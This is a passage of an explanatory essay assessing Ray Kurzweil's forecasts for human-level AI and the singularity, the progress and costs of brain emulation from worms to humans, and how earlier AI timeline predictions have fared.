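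More recently, Kurzweil has kept the 2029 date but changed the calculation behind it. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), a radio interview, he said he had figured that human ability takes about a trillion calculations per second and that computers would reach this level in 2029. He was describing a chart of calculations per dollar. If he meant a trillion per dollar, $1,000 would buy 10^15, a tenth of what the 2005 book required. This version also leaves no separate decade for software.

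The power of a $1,000 computer is a poor guide to when the first human-level AI will appear, because a company or government can use a much bigger machine. Rathi (2022) notes in *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* that the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku ran at 488 petaflops, or nearly 5 × 10^17 calculations per second. By Kurzweil's functional estimate, that is about fifty human brains. Slow progress in home computers therefore needn't delay human-level AI, but enough hardware doesn't guarantee it either, since nobody had the software to make Fugaku as capable as even one person.

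### The calculation behind 2045

The price of computing matters much more for 2045, because Kurzweil defines that date by the total amount of machine intelligence people can afford to build. He multiplies 10^16 calculations per second by about ten billion people, which gives 10^26 for the whole of humanity. Then he compares this with the computers that people will make in a single year:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10^17 calculations per second, and the world spends $1 trillion a year on computing. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so the year's new machines can do 10^26 calculations per second, about as many as all human brains.
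2. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10^26. The same trillion dollars now buys 10^35, which is a billion times as much as all human brains.

Kurzweil didn't date the singularity to the early 2030s because he thought matching human brainpower would not expand intelligence profoundly enough, whereas a billionfold increase would.

The multiplication is right, but the assumed price changes are strange. Computing power per dollar grows only tenfold between 2025 and the early 2030s. It then grows a billionfold in about thirteen years, which requires 30 doublings, or one every five months. Kurzweil says his shortcuts might raise the early-2030s figure to 10^20, but reaching 10^26 from there would still require a doubling every eight months, and he had never reported a doubling time shorter than a year.

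AI Impacts points out that the argument compares the brains alive at one time with the computers made in one year, when it should count all the computers in use. This matters little if computers last only a few years. More seriously, Kurzweil gives no reason for choosing a billionfold increase as the threshold. An exponential curve has no point where growth changes in kind. A thousandfold or a trillionfold increase would be just as defensible, and each would give a different date.

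In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), a reply to the writer Kevin Kelly, Kurzweil compared the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, which is difficult to see past from outside. This explains why he likes the word "singularity", but not why he places it in 2045. In 2005 he could have answered that the exact threshold hardly mattered, because with a doubling every five months, a threshold a thousand times lower would bring the date forward by only about four years.

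### What happened to computing prices

Kurzweil reports that by 2024 a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after adjusting for inflation. Honigmann, in a review for *The Spectator*, puts the 2005 figure at around 12 million calculations per second per dollar. Kurzweil told Science Friday that the latest figure on his chart was 135 billion. The table compares the prices he assumed in 2005 with actual prices, which are extended beyond 2023 using his current estimate that computing power per dollar doubles every sixteen months.

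| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000, as assumed in 2005 | Actual, or on the current trend |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | more than 10^9 | 1.2 × 10^10 |
| 2025 | 10^16 | 4 × 10^14 |
| 2032 | 10^17 | 1.5 × 10^16 |
| 2045 | 10^26 | 10^19 |

*Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay published twenty years after Kurzweil's book, similarly finds that computing per dollar was two orders of magnitude behind Kurzweil's schedule by 2023. The best value on his chart that year was a Google TPU, a chip designed for AI, so the shortfall exists even with specialized chips, one of the shortcuts that were supposed to bring brain-level computing forward to 2020.

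Kurzweil was right that improvement would continue after Moore's law ended, and the gain was 11,200-fold in under two decades. But he also predicted that the doubling time would keep shrinking, and it hasn't. In 2001 he said he had expected a straight line on his chart and got a curve that bent upwards. In 2024 he told Science Friday that it was "an absolutely straight line". A straight line on that chart means exponential growth at a constant rate, whereas the 2045 calculation depends on the rate increasing.

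If computing power per dollar keeps doubling every sixteen months, $1 trillion will buy about 10^28 calculations per second in 2045. That would be a little over a hundred times the capacity of all human brains. The same money would not buy a billion times their capacity until about 2075. Spending ten times as much would bring that date forward by less than five years.

Kurzweil now usually speaks of a millionfold increase. In a lecture in October 2025, he said that once people have fully merged with AI, their intelligence "will expand a millionfold" by 2045, according to MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025). His new target is a thousand times lower than his old one, but the date is the same. At the current rate, the old calculation would reach a millionfold in about 2062. One person could get there sooner, because a million times the computing power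 of one brain is 10^22 calculations per second. In 2045 that would cost about $800,000, which a rich person could afford, though it would be too expensive to buy for everyone.

All of this assumes that the sixteen-month doublings continue. *Halfway to the Singularity* estimates that $1,000 is more likely to buy 10^15 or 10^16 calculations per second by 2045, at most about 75 times the 2023 figure. That would be a drastic slowdown, and the record so far gives little reason to expect one. In *Appendix L*, Bess objects more generally that exponential growth can last for a while in one area, but that enough doublings will overwhelm any physical system. Kurzweil agrees that there are limits, but he calculates that one kilogram of matter could in principle perform 10^42 calculations per second, so he thinks computing is still very far from them. The known laws of physics may well leave that much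 room for growth, but they don't determine how quickly engineers will use it.

### Nanobots and the merger

In Kurzweil's plan, the extra computing power becomes part of people's minds. He told the MIT audience that during the 2030s, robots the size of molecules will enter the brain through its capillaries, the smallest blood vessels, and link it to the cloud, so no surgeon would have to open the skull. He compares this to having a phone in the brain. The robots would connect to the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles abstract thought, and computers in the cloud would run further layers of artificial neurons. *Halfway to the Singularity* says the link would need from a few million to a few tens of millions of channels.

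People would change gradually under this plan. Someone might first use the connection to look up a name, then to follow a difficult proof, and later to think thoughts that no unaided brain could hold. Each improvement in the cloud would add to the mind of everyone connected to it. Kurzweil expects the artificial part of a person's mind to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part by the time the connection works, and millions of times by 2045. Because the change would be gradual, the precise date depends on the threshold he chose.

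He has also changed which part of the process he calls the singularity. In *So what is the singularity?*, a set of questions and answers on his website, Kurzweil calls the merger "just the precursor" to the singularity, which comes when machine intelligence redesigns itself so fast that people without enhancements can't follow. In the 2024 book and the MIT lecture, he calls the merger itself the singularity. The older definition is close to I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, while the newer one depends on a medical technology.

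The lawyer Ralph Losey, reviewing the 2024 book for JD Supra (2024), reports that Kurzweil expects a "sudden explosion of knowledge" once AI matches the best human experts, but that people will have to wait until the 2040s to merge with it, partly because the US Food and Drug Administration may be slow to approve robots for the brain. This wait helps to explain the sixteen years between his two dates.

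The long wait is a problem for the plan because if AI is already superhuman in the early 2030s, it may have had more than ten years to change the world before most people can connect to it. Cassandra, the prophet of Greek myth, raises a similar worry in an imaginary dialogue in Kurzweil's last chapter. She suggests that AI might find people too slow to deal with and do everything itself. He answers that people can keep up for a while by communicating with it through immersive virtual reality. But virtual reality doesn't make people think faster, and by his own figures, neurons work at several hundred cycles per second while digital circuits work at several billion.

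A working connection would not remove the difference in speed either. If the artificial part has a million times the capacity of the biological part, it will do nearly all the thinking. Kurzweil says AI will be an extension of ourselves, but people might reasonably wonder whether they would still be in charge, or would have survived the change at all.

The robots are also behind schedule. Rathi reports that in 2005 Kurzweil expected nanobots a few thousandths of a millimetre in size to be scanning living brains by the 2020s. Losey wrote in 2024 that the tools the merger needs were far beyond current knowledge. Existing brain implants show that computers can exchange signals with neurons, but a surgeon has to insert them. The implants are weak evidence that millions of robots could swim to the right neurons and stay there safely for years.

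### Allen's complexity brake

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published the best-known attack on Kurzweil's timetable. In extracts reprinted in the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), they write that the law of accelerating returns is only a claim about past trends, and that such laws "will work until they don't". They argue that faster computers would not be enough for a singularity, because running today's software faster doesn't make it smarter. Smarter software would first require a scientific understanding of human thought, and researchers were only "scraping the surface" of that.

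Allen expected the understanding to come slowly because the more scientists learn about the brain, the more complicated the next level turns out to be. He called this the "complexity brake". According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, he thought people could get the software by understanding the brain, duplicating one, or building something equivalent from scratch. Duplication would still require knowing how the parts behave, and AI research didn't seem to be speeding up. He therefore thought none of the three would succeed by 2045.

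In a long reply, Kurzweil complained that Allen had apparently not read the book. He compared his law of accelerating returns to the laws of thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule, but a gas as a whole behaves very predictably. In the same way, individual inventions are unpredictable, but the overall price of computing follows a smooth path. This explains well how irregular events could produce a regular trend. But nobody has derived Kurzweil's law from the behaviour of engineers, as physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the motion of its molecules, so the law remains a pattern in past data, as Allen said.

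Kurzweil had a better answer to the complexity brake. The genome contains the brain's design, which he estimated at only tens of millions of bytes. The brain has about 100 trillion connections. If the design takes 50 million bytes, or 400 million bits, there is only one bit for every 250,000 connections, so the genome can't specify them one by one and must reuse the same patterns. Kurzweil thought the cortex contained about a billion similar pattern-recognition units, and that researchers who understood one of them would already understand much about the rest.

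This limits how many separate design ideas the brain can contain, but it doesn't show that people will find them quickly, because a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand. Kurzweil admits that the translation from genome to brain is "not straightforward". The thirty or so neurons in a lobster's stomach have puzzled researchers for decades, though the instructions for them must take up only a tiny part of the lobster's genome.

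Allen said developers would first have to learn how people think, and Kurzweil expected them to reverse-engineer the brain region by region. The success of large language models counts against both views, because developers built them without doing either. Kurzweil's 2029 date looks much better now than it did in 2011, even though his explanation of how people would get there doesn't.

Allen's objection applies much better to the 2045 forecast. A robot that links a neuron to the cloud has to send signals the brain can use, so its designers need to know what the neuron's signals mean. They can't avoid this neuroscience by training a model on text. Kurzweil could reply that superhuman AI will do the neuroscience, and this may be his strongest argument today, given how much AI has achieved in mathematics. But researchers would still have to test a theory of the brain on living tissue, and doctors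 would then need years of trials to learn whether the implants caused harm.

### Choosing the milestones

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil traces the acceleration he sees in computers back through the history of life. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, the major steps of the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions, and our own species took hundreds of thousands. Fire and the wheel followed, and eventually the World Wide Web, which spread within a few years.

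Lists like this tend to show acceleration whether or not there is any, because people remember recent events in more detail. A list that counts the origin of cells as one event and the web as another combines a vast number of biological inventions into the first entry. Kurzweil tried to answer this objection in 2005 by plotting fifteen lists of milestones, most of them made by other people, which showed a similar pattern. But everyone who made them lived recently, so they probably shared the same bias.

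Other milestones do not fit Kurzweil's claim that progress is accelerating. *Halfway to the Singularity* points out that nobody has surpassed the Moon landings in more than half a century, and that passenger aircraft fly about as fast as they did 70 years ago. By the end of the 1970s, three-quarters of American households already had a colour television and a washing machine. These examples are selective too, but no worse than Kurzweil's.

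Productivity is a fairer test because it covers the whole economy. According to the same essay, US productivity grew by 112 percent between 1950 and 1984 but by only 73 percent between 1985 and 2019. Annual growth fell from about 2.2 percent to 1.6 percent during the decades when computers spread to almost every desk. The slowdown doesn't refute a law that applies only to information technology, but it is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's broader claim that technical progress as a whole doubles its speed every decade, since productivity growth should then have risen sharply. AI may yet raise productivity growth, but a rise that hasn't happened isn't evidence for his claim.

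### What Kurzweil now means by 2029

Kurzweil still gives 2029 as his date for human-level AI, though he told Science Friday in 2024 that it "probably will happen sooner than that". Other people had moved their forecasts so much earlier that he joked in his book about now being one of the forecasters who expect it later.

He has kept a later date than some of them partly because his standard for AGI is higher. Losey explains that for Kurzweil, AGI must match the best human experts in every field, including medicine, law, engineering and the design of AI itself. No human has ever come close to that. A system that could do most office jobs as well as an average employee would meet several other definitions of AGI but not his.

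His version of the Turing test is also much harder than most. Under the rules of a bet he made with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, the machine has to show the language and common sense of a person. Kurzweil thinks a program that could pass would have to hide some of its abilities, because solving any mathematical problem instantly would reveal that it was a machine. In the 2024 book, he named three remaining weaknesses of the best AI systems: they lost track of long conversations, lacked common sense about the physical world, and missed social cues such as tone of voice. He expected developers to overcome all three by 2029.

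For Kurzweil's forecast to come true, AI must match the best people even in its weakest field by the end of 2029, which is harder than the headlines suggest. By late 2026 AI had solved mathematical problems that had defeated the best human experts, but its designs for new tests of AI were still of no use to METR. Under Kurzweil's definition, success in mathematics can't make up for a failure like that.

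## How much of a brain has been emulated, and when a human one is expected

As of late 2026, nobody has made a faithful emulation of any animal, not even a worm with 300 neurons. Researchers trying to emulate a brain record its activity while the animal is alive, map its wiring after death, and build a model that combines the two. All three steps have advanced a great deal since Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, though Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

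### Five animals

The table shows how far recording and mapping had come by September 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Most single neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | Complete since 1986 | About 150 |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, proofreading under way | About 80,000 |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Complete | Tens of thousands |
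| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, or 0.2 percent | About 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, or less than 0.0001 percent | About 100 |

The worm is the most discouraging case. Researchers took 15 years to trace its first wiring map by hand from several animals. They have since mapped about ten individuals, and up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. No one has yet emulated the worm, which suggests that a wiring map is not enough.

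An experiment on the worm's head helps explain why nobody has emulated its brain. Researchers switched on single neurons with light and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that the wiring map did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they have no synapse with.

The most complete worm model so far, BAAIWorm, appeared in 2024. It simulates 136 of the worm's 300 neurons in detail and connects them to a virtual body with 96 muscles. The virtual worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real one does. But real worms also learn which smells go with food, search systematically when food runs out, and sleep.

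Another group trained neural networks to predict the worm's brain activity from recordings of 284 animals, without simulating the underlying biology. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 time steps, or roughly 14 seconds. The results imply that predicting 180 steps, about two minutes, would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

Zebrafish larvae are transparent, so researchers can image most of the brain in a living fish. One team recorded the activity of more than 70,000 neurons in a single larva for two hours and is now mapping the same fish's wiring. In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues expected this map within a year or so. Together, the map and the recording would show how the neurons in nearly a whole vertebrate brain connect and what they did, the combination modellers most need.

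The largest finished mouse project mapped a cubic millimetre of the visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By January 2025, people had checked the output fibres of only about 1,700 of those neurons. Before such maps existed, the Blue Brain Project modelled 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex by placing typical cells in a virtual volume and connecting them where their branches came close. The model's activity resembled that of real tissue, but this is weak evidence that the model was right, because many different settings of neurons and synapses can produce similar activity.

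Models of the human brain match its number of neurons but little else. Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips, at best 65 times slower than real time. Their brain scans showed roughly how strongly each three-millimetre cube of tissue connects to the others, but not which neuron connects to which, so the simulation is not a copy of any person's brain.

### Why no brain has been recorded whole

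An ideal brain recording would capture every spike, the brief electrical pulse a neuron sends, from every neuron. No one has recorded even 90 percent of the spikes from 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain.

The recordings that cover the most neurons use a protein that glows when calcium enters an active cell. The glow fades slowly, and the microscope usually takes only one to 30 pictures a second. A motor neuron in a young zebrafish can fire 40 or 50 times a second, so taking one picture a second shows that the neuron was active but not when it fired.

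Other proteins respond directly to voltage and are fast enough to show single spikes, but their signals are weak, and a very short exposure collects little light. In the best result so far, researchers imaged a quarter to a third of a zebrafish larva's neurons about 200 times a second, but in only one fish. Electrodes are also fast, but each records only nearby cells.

Anatomy also makes brains hard to image. A fly's brain is small enough to image whole, but air-filled breathing tubes run through it and scatter the light. In a mouse, single cells can be imaged sharply with light only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres of the brain. Optical methods also require genetically modified neurons, which rules them out for people. Most recordings last minutes or hours, so they miss nearly everything an animal does in its life.

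Mapping a brain's wiring is easier than recording its activity in one respect, because a dead brain keeps still and researchers can slice and photograph it for years. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect a lasting imbalance, in which people can map ever larger brains but can't record the activity of each cell. They think a complete recording of a human brain may never be possible.

To emulate a human brain, researchers would then have to work out what each neuron does from its appearance and the molecules it contains. In slices of mouse cortex, the size of a synapse predicts its strength well, which is some evidence that this is possible. The plan is to learn such rules in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can measure both structure and activity, and then apply them to mammals. Nobody knows whether rules learned in a fly will work in a human cortex.

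### A fly model built from wiring

The fly has given the most encouraging results. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues modelled more than 127,000 neurons of an adult fly's brain, using a wiring map that had taken 33 person-years of proofreading. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, which leak away with time, and fires when the total passes a threshold. All the neurons have the same settings. The strength of the connection from one neuron to another is

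w = W · s · n

where n is the number of synapses between them, s is +1 if the first neuron excites the second and −1 if it inhibits it, and W is a constant that is the same for the whole brain. Shiu's team adjusted only W. They chose it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube, fired at about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

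They then stimulated or silenced other neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies. The model got 91 percent of 164 predictions right. That is a high score for a model with one adjustable number, and it shows that the wiring alone determines much of what happens between tasting sugar and eating it.

However, the tests mostly concerned feeding and antennal cleaning, two nearly reflexive behaviours that biologists already understood well. Unlike a living fly's neurons, the model's are silent until stimulated. The model also leaves out learning and treats dopamine and similar chemicals as simple excitation.

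### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems attracted wide attention with a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off itself, walks on and starts eating. Shiu, who co-wrote the 2025 survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, was on the team and owns shares in the company. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the team combined Shiu's brain model with a published model of the fly's visual system and a virtual body with 87 joints.

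The simulation repeats four steps every 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world stimulate the matching sensory neurons. Sugar under a leg activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model works out which other neurons fire as a result.
3. The program reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Two of them control turning, one controls forward speed, and others trigger grooming or feeding.
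4. Separate controllers turn these commands into leg movements, which change what the fly senses next.

The walking comes from existing controllers, not from the brain model. These controllers had been trained to imitate the walking of real flies, and the team modified them slightly. The team also chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. Eon Systems compares this to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel and pedals, without simulating the engine.

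The company is frank about the limits:

- The neurons are heavily simplified, and the team had to infer which chemical each one uses to signal.
- Hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing, although a real fly reacts differently to sugar when it is full.
- The program reads only a handful of more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of the brain, and in real flies these neurons work in groups.
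- The visual system runs but has little effect on what the fly does. The company calls it somewhat "decorative".
- Fifteen milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours.
- The demonstration doesn't prove that structure alone can produce everything a fly does.

The video therefore makes the brain model look more capable than it is. Much of what seems lifelike, such as the coordination of six legs, comes from the trained controllers. A short program with a rule like "turn towards the sugar, and stop when dusty" might produce a similar video with the same body. Researchers could test how much the wiring contributes by shuffling the connections at random and seeing which behaviours remain. Shiu's earlier experiments are better evidence for the brain model than the video is, because they compared the model with living flies neuron by neuron.

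### The September demonstrations, and the word "upload"

On 3 September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the journal publication of a wiring map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, the largest brain map to date. The team had already released the map in 2025. It covers about 166,000 neurons, including some 33,000 in the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord.

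Within days people were posting videos of this "fly" playing video games, driving a robot and trading cryptocurrency. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the code where he could find it and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had been overtrained on a single song and made little use of what it saw. In other projects, programmers had trained a flexible network on top of the wiring map, or adjusted the map itself by training. A large enough trained network can learn a game with or without a fly's brain, so we learn little about flies from such projects.

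Mineault also notes that a wiring map gives no synaptic strengths, signal delays or electrical properties of cells. Shiu's model, and therefore Eon's fly, fills these gaps with the same values throughout the brain.

The map of the nerve cord could make one of Eon's shortcuts unnecessary. In a real fly, commands from the brain pass through circuits in the cord that help to coordinate the legs. Now that the cord is mapped, modellers can try to simulate those circuits instead of choosing the links by hand and training a controller. Mineault therefore calls the cord a potential game changer, but he says that getting an intact wiring map to run the full loop from sensation to movement is still a research problem.

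Eon's fly is a coarse, partial emulation of a fly brain but not an upload, because an upload has to preserve an individual. Even among genetically identical flies, some tend to turn left and others right, and the preference persists for days. An upload of a left-turning fly should have the same tendency. The female whose brain supplied the map died before anyone thought to compare her with a model, and Eon reports no test of this kind. A model in which every neuron has the same settings has probably lost much of what made her different from other flies.

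### Scanning a human brain

A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. To follow the thinnest nerve fibres, a microscope needs a resolution of 10 to 20 nanometres. The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once and manage up to 200 million voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, per second in continuous use. At 10 nanometres, one cubic millimetre contains 10^15 voxels, so a human brain takes

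(1.2 × 10^6 × 10^15) / (2 × 10^8) = 6 × 10^12 seconds

which is about 190,000 years for one microscope. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 30,000 microscopes running for ten years, or 300,000 microscope-years. The two figures agree well enough, since real scanning speeds vary by a factor of two.

Buying 30,000 microscopes at $500,000 to $10 million each would cost $15 billion to $300 billion before maintenance. But laboratories that count all their expenses report $1,000 to $5,000 per hour of use, and at those rates 190,000 years of scanning would cost $1.7 trillion to $8 trillion. A project of this size would surely get a better price, but an estimate of around $100 billion, which covers little more than the machines, is optimistic.

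Expansion microscopy, a newer method, could be much cheaper. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells, enlarging everything in it about 16 times, so that an ordinary light microscope can see single synapses. Coloured labels can also show which proteins each synapse contains, which electron microscopy mostly can't. In one demonstration, a standard microscope imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in six and a half hours. At that speed, one microscope would take nearly 900,000 years to image a human brain.

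Other light microscopes already collect data about 56 times faster, though at a resolution too low to follow every fibre. If their speed could be combined with the new way of preparing tissue, imaging a human brain would take roughly 16,000 microscope-years. These microscopes cost $175,000 to $250,000 each, so buying enough to finish in a year would cost $3 billion to $4 billion. Seven could image a mouse brain in a year. Nobody has yet combined the two methods, and each extra set of protein labels needs another round of staining and imaging.

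Once a brain has been scanned, its neurons must be reconstructed. Software traces each neuron through millions of images, and people correct its mistakes. In the cubic millimetre of human cortex that researchers have scanned, experts needed more than three and a half hours per neuron. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people. A recent AI system sped up proofreading 84-fold on high-quality images of mouse tissue. The same speedup for a human brain would reduce the work to a year for about 1.8 million people. More improvements of this size would make reconstruction affordable, and AI is better placed to take over reconstruction than any other part of the job.

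The cost per neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for zebrafish larvae. Even at $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. Mammalian neurons are also larger and more tangled than those of zebrafish larvae. Correcting the local branches of one large neuron in a mouse's cortex has cost about $400 in labour alone.

Storage is less of a problem. Uncompressed images of a human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, a large share of the world's roughly 16 zettabytes of digital storage. But existing software can compress such images up to 128-fold without spoiling the reconstruction, and the largest data centres could then hold them.

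### Running the copy

The computing a human emulation would need depends on how much detail it requires, which nobody knows. The 2008 roadmap gave a range from 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second. Zanichelli and colleagues work through a case of medium detail, in which each neuron has five electrical compartments and synapses weaken with use and recover over short periods.

Synapses account for most of the work. The cortex alone has about 164 trillion of them, and a standard simulation updates each one 10,000 times a second. At about ten operations per update, that makes

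1.64 × 10^14 × 10^4 × 10 ≈ 1.6 × 10^19 operations per second

or nine times the speed of El Capitan, one of the fastest supercomputers. Zanichelli and colleagues compare the requirement with Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 AI chips that can in theory perform more than 10^20 operations per second. This comparison is too generous. The chips reach that speed only when they multiply large blocks of numbers, as AI models do. On the scattered updates of a brain simulation, each might manage 10^14 at best, which makes 10^19 for the whole cluster, slightly too little even if nothing else slowed it down.

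Programmers can avoid most of this work. Neurons in the human cortex often fire only a few times a second or less, so the great majority of updates change nothing of interest. A simulation that updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it could need hundreds of times less computation. Few of the tools neuroscientists use on graphics chips work this way yet.

Memory use is harder to reduce, because the computer has to keep the state of every synapse ready, even idle ones. If each synapse needs four 32-bit numbers, or 16 bytes, the cortex takes up 2.6 petabytes. The largest AI chips in 2025 had 288 gigabytes of fast memory each, so one person's emulation would occupy about 9,000 of them. The chips would also have to exchange signals thousands of times a second, and the connections between chips have improved much more slowly than the chips themselves.

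If a chip rented for $2 an hour, running one emulation would cost $18,000 an hour. This is a serious problem for Hanson's forecast, in which copies of one contract lawyer drive down the wages of all other contract lawyers. Memory would have to become several hundred times cheaper before that could happen. By then, the copies would also have to compete with AI systems that do legal work on a few chips.

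### How synapses change

These estimates leave out long-term learning. An emulation built to this specification could hold a short conversation but would not form a lasting memory of it. Someone who wanted to live on as an upload, or to employ one, would need a copy that can learn.

To add learning, modellers have to know how each kind of synapse grows stronger or weaker with experience. Under one well-known rule, a synapse gets stronger if a signal arrives a few hundredths of a second before the receiving neuron fires, and weaker if it arrives just after. The rule matches some laboratory experiments but fails when neurons fire in rapid bursts. Over days, neurons also grow new synapses and lose old ones.

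These changes are difficult to study because the microscopes that show synapses in full detail destroy the tissue. Researchers can examine a synapse in this detail before or after an animal learns something, but not both. They can watch living synapses in less detail, or compare many animals, but Zanichelli and colleagues say that researchers still largely cannot track such changes reliably.

A small error in these rules could matter more than a small error in the scan. Someone who loses a few synapses is still the same person in most respects, but an emulation that learned slightly too fast, or forgot slightly too easily, would drift further from the original every day. A test on its first day wouldn't reveal this, so the modellers would have to observe it for months.

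### When neuroscientists expect a human emulation

Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists, whose median estimates were around 2045 for emulating a worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. Neuroscientists know the difficulties best, but that doesn't make them good at predicting dates a century away. The worm estimate is the most informative because the obstacles to emulating a worm are the clearest. That date is almost sixty years after the worm's wiring was mapped. If mammals took similarly long, a complete scan of a human brain would not mean that an emulation was near.

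People also often quote a median date of 2064 for a human emulation, crediting it to different works by Sandberg. It probably comes from a 2014 paper, not the 2008 roadmap. In that paper, he simulated many possible futures with varying assumptions about progress in computing, scanning and neuroscience. The date depends on assumptions he made before anyone had mapped an adult fly's brain and before AI began to speed up the tracing of neurons.

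The sixty-year gap between 2064 and 2125 fairly reflects how little anyone knows. Funding could also change the dates. Zanichelli and colleagues think a successful mouse emulation would probably trigger massive investment in a human one, and a field of 500 people could grow quickly.

### What advanced AI could speed up

AI would help most with the work done on computers. It could trace neurons without human proofreaders, write more efficient simulations, and search for models that fit the recordings. If AI did all of this, the 300 billion hours of human proofreading would no longer be needed, and emulating a human brain would not have to wait for a few hundred specialists to do each task in turn.

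Physical work is harder to speed up. Preparing one piece of tissue for expansion microscopy takes four or five days, and a human brain would yield more than a million pieces of a cubic millimetre each. A company could process thousands at a time, but it would first have to build the microscopes and laboratories. It would also need to test the process on mice, because scanning destroys the brain, and if a protein that wasn't recorded turns out to matter, nobody can measure it afterwards. If the test is whether a copied mouse remembers and learns as the original would have, researchers would have to train mice, scan them and run the copies long enough to find out.

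Even with superhuman AI and plenty of money, emulating a human brain in less than a year would be very hard, and several years seems more likely. That would still be long before 2125. A forecaster who expects strong AI soon should therefore expect human emulation after strong AI, but much sooner than most neuroscientists do.

Human brain emulation would come before strong AI only if AI software stalled for decades while brain research continued without much help from better AI. As of 2026, that looks unlikely, and AI will probably do much of the work of emulating the first person.

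## How earlier dates for strong AI have held up

People have forecast dates for strong AI for more than sixty years, but it did not arrive by any of the dates that passed before 2026. The table lists some of the best-known forecasts. Its wording for those by Good, Moravec and Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, follows The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that collects failed forecasts.

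| Forecaster | Made in | Claim | Due | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1965 | Machines will be able to do "any work a man can do" | 1985 | Missed |
| I. J. Good | 1965 | People will probably build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century | 2000 | Missed |
| Hans Moravec | 1988 | Computers will have humanlike abilities | About 2010 | Missed |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence will arrive | Between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
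| Ray Kurzweil | 1999 | A computer will pass the Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | The singularity will arrive | 2045 | Open |

Good had been even more optimistic in 1962, when he thought the breakthrough likely by 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten, according to *Machines of Loving Grace*. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, a deadline that passed in 2023, but he also said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. If judged by the 2030 date, his is the oldest forecast in the table that can still come true.

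Simon also made a narrower forecast with his colleague Allen Newell. In 1958 they predicted that a computer would win the world chess championship within ten years. A computer first beat the world champion in 1997, 39 years after the forecast. If Simon's forecast about all human work is late by the same factor, it will come true in about 2043. One case is no basis for a rule, but it shows that a forecaster can be right that something is possible even when the predicted date is badly wrong.

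### Always twenty years away?

According to an old joke, strong AI is always twenty years away. The economist John Quiggin was still making it in October 2026, in *The Singularity has been postponed*, where he compared superhuman AI to fusion power. The joke implies that forecasters choose a date near enough to make their work seem important but too distant for anyone to hold them to it.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested earlier predictions in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, two researchers at the Singularity Institute, had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950 from the literature, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of those 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50 percent chance, or the median answer where a source reported several experts. Some cases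 took judgement, since a phrase such as "within thirty years" could mean a range or a deadline.

The study attributed 62 predictions to experts, and 21 of them (34 percent) put AI 16 to 25 years away. So did 13 of the other 33 predictions (39 percent). These are large shares for a ten-year band, but almost two-thirds of the forecasts fell outside it. Many pairs of forecasts were fifty years apart, so the joke exaggerates how much forecasters agree.

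Armstrong and Sotala also tested what Kevin Kelly named the Maes–Garreau law in 2007. It holds that people who predict AI expect it near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from dying. They found little support for it. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. About nine would have done so by chance if the gaps between the two dates had been spread evenly over sixty years.

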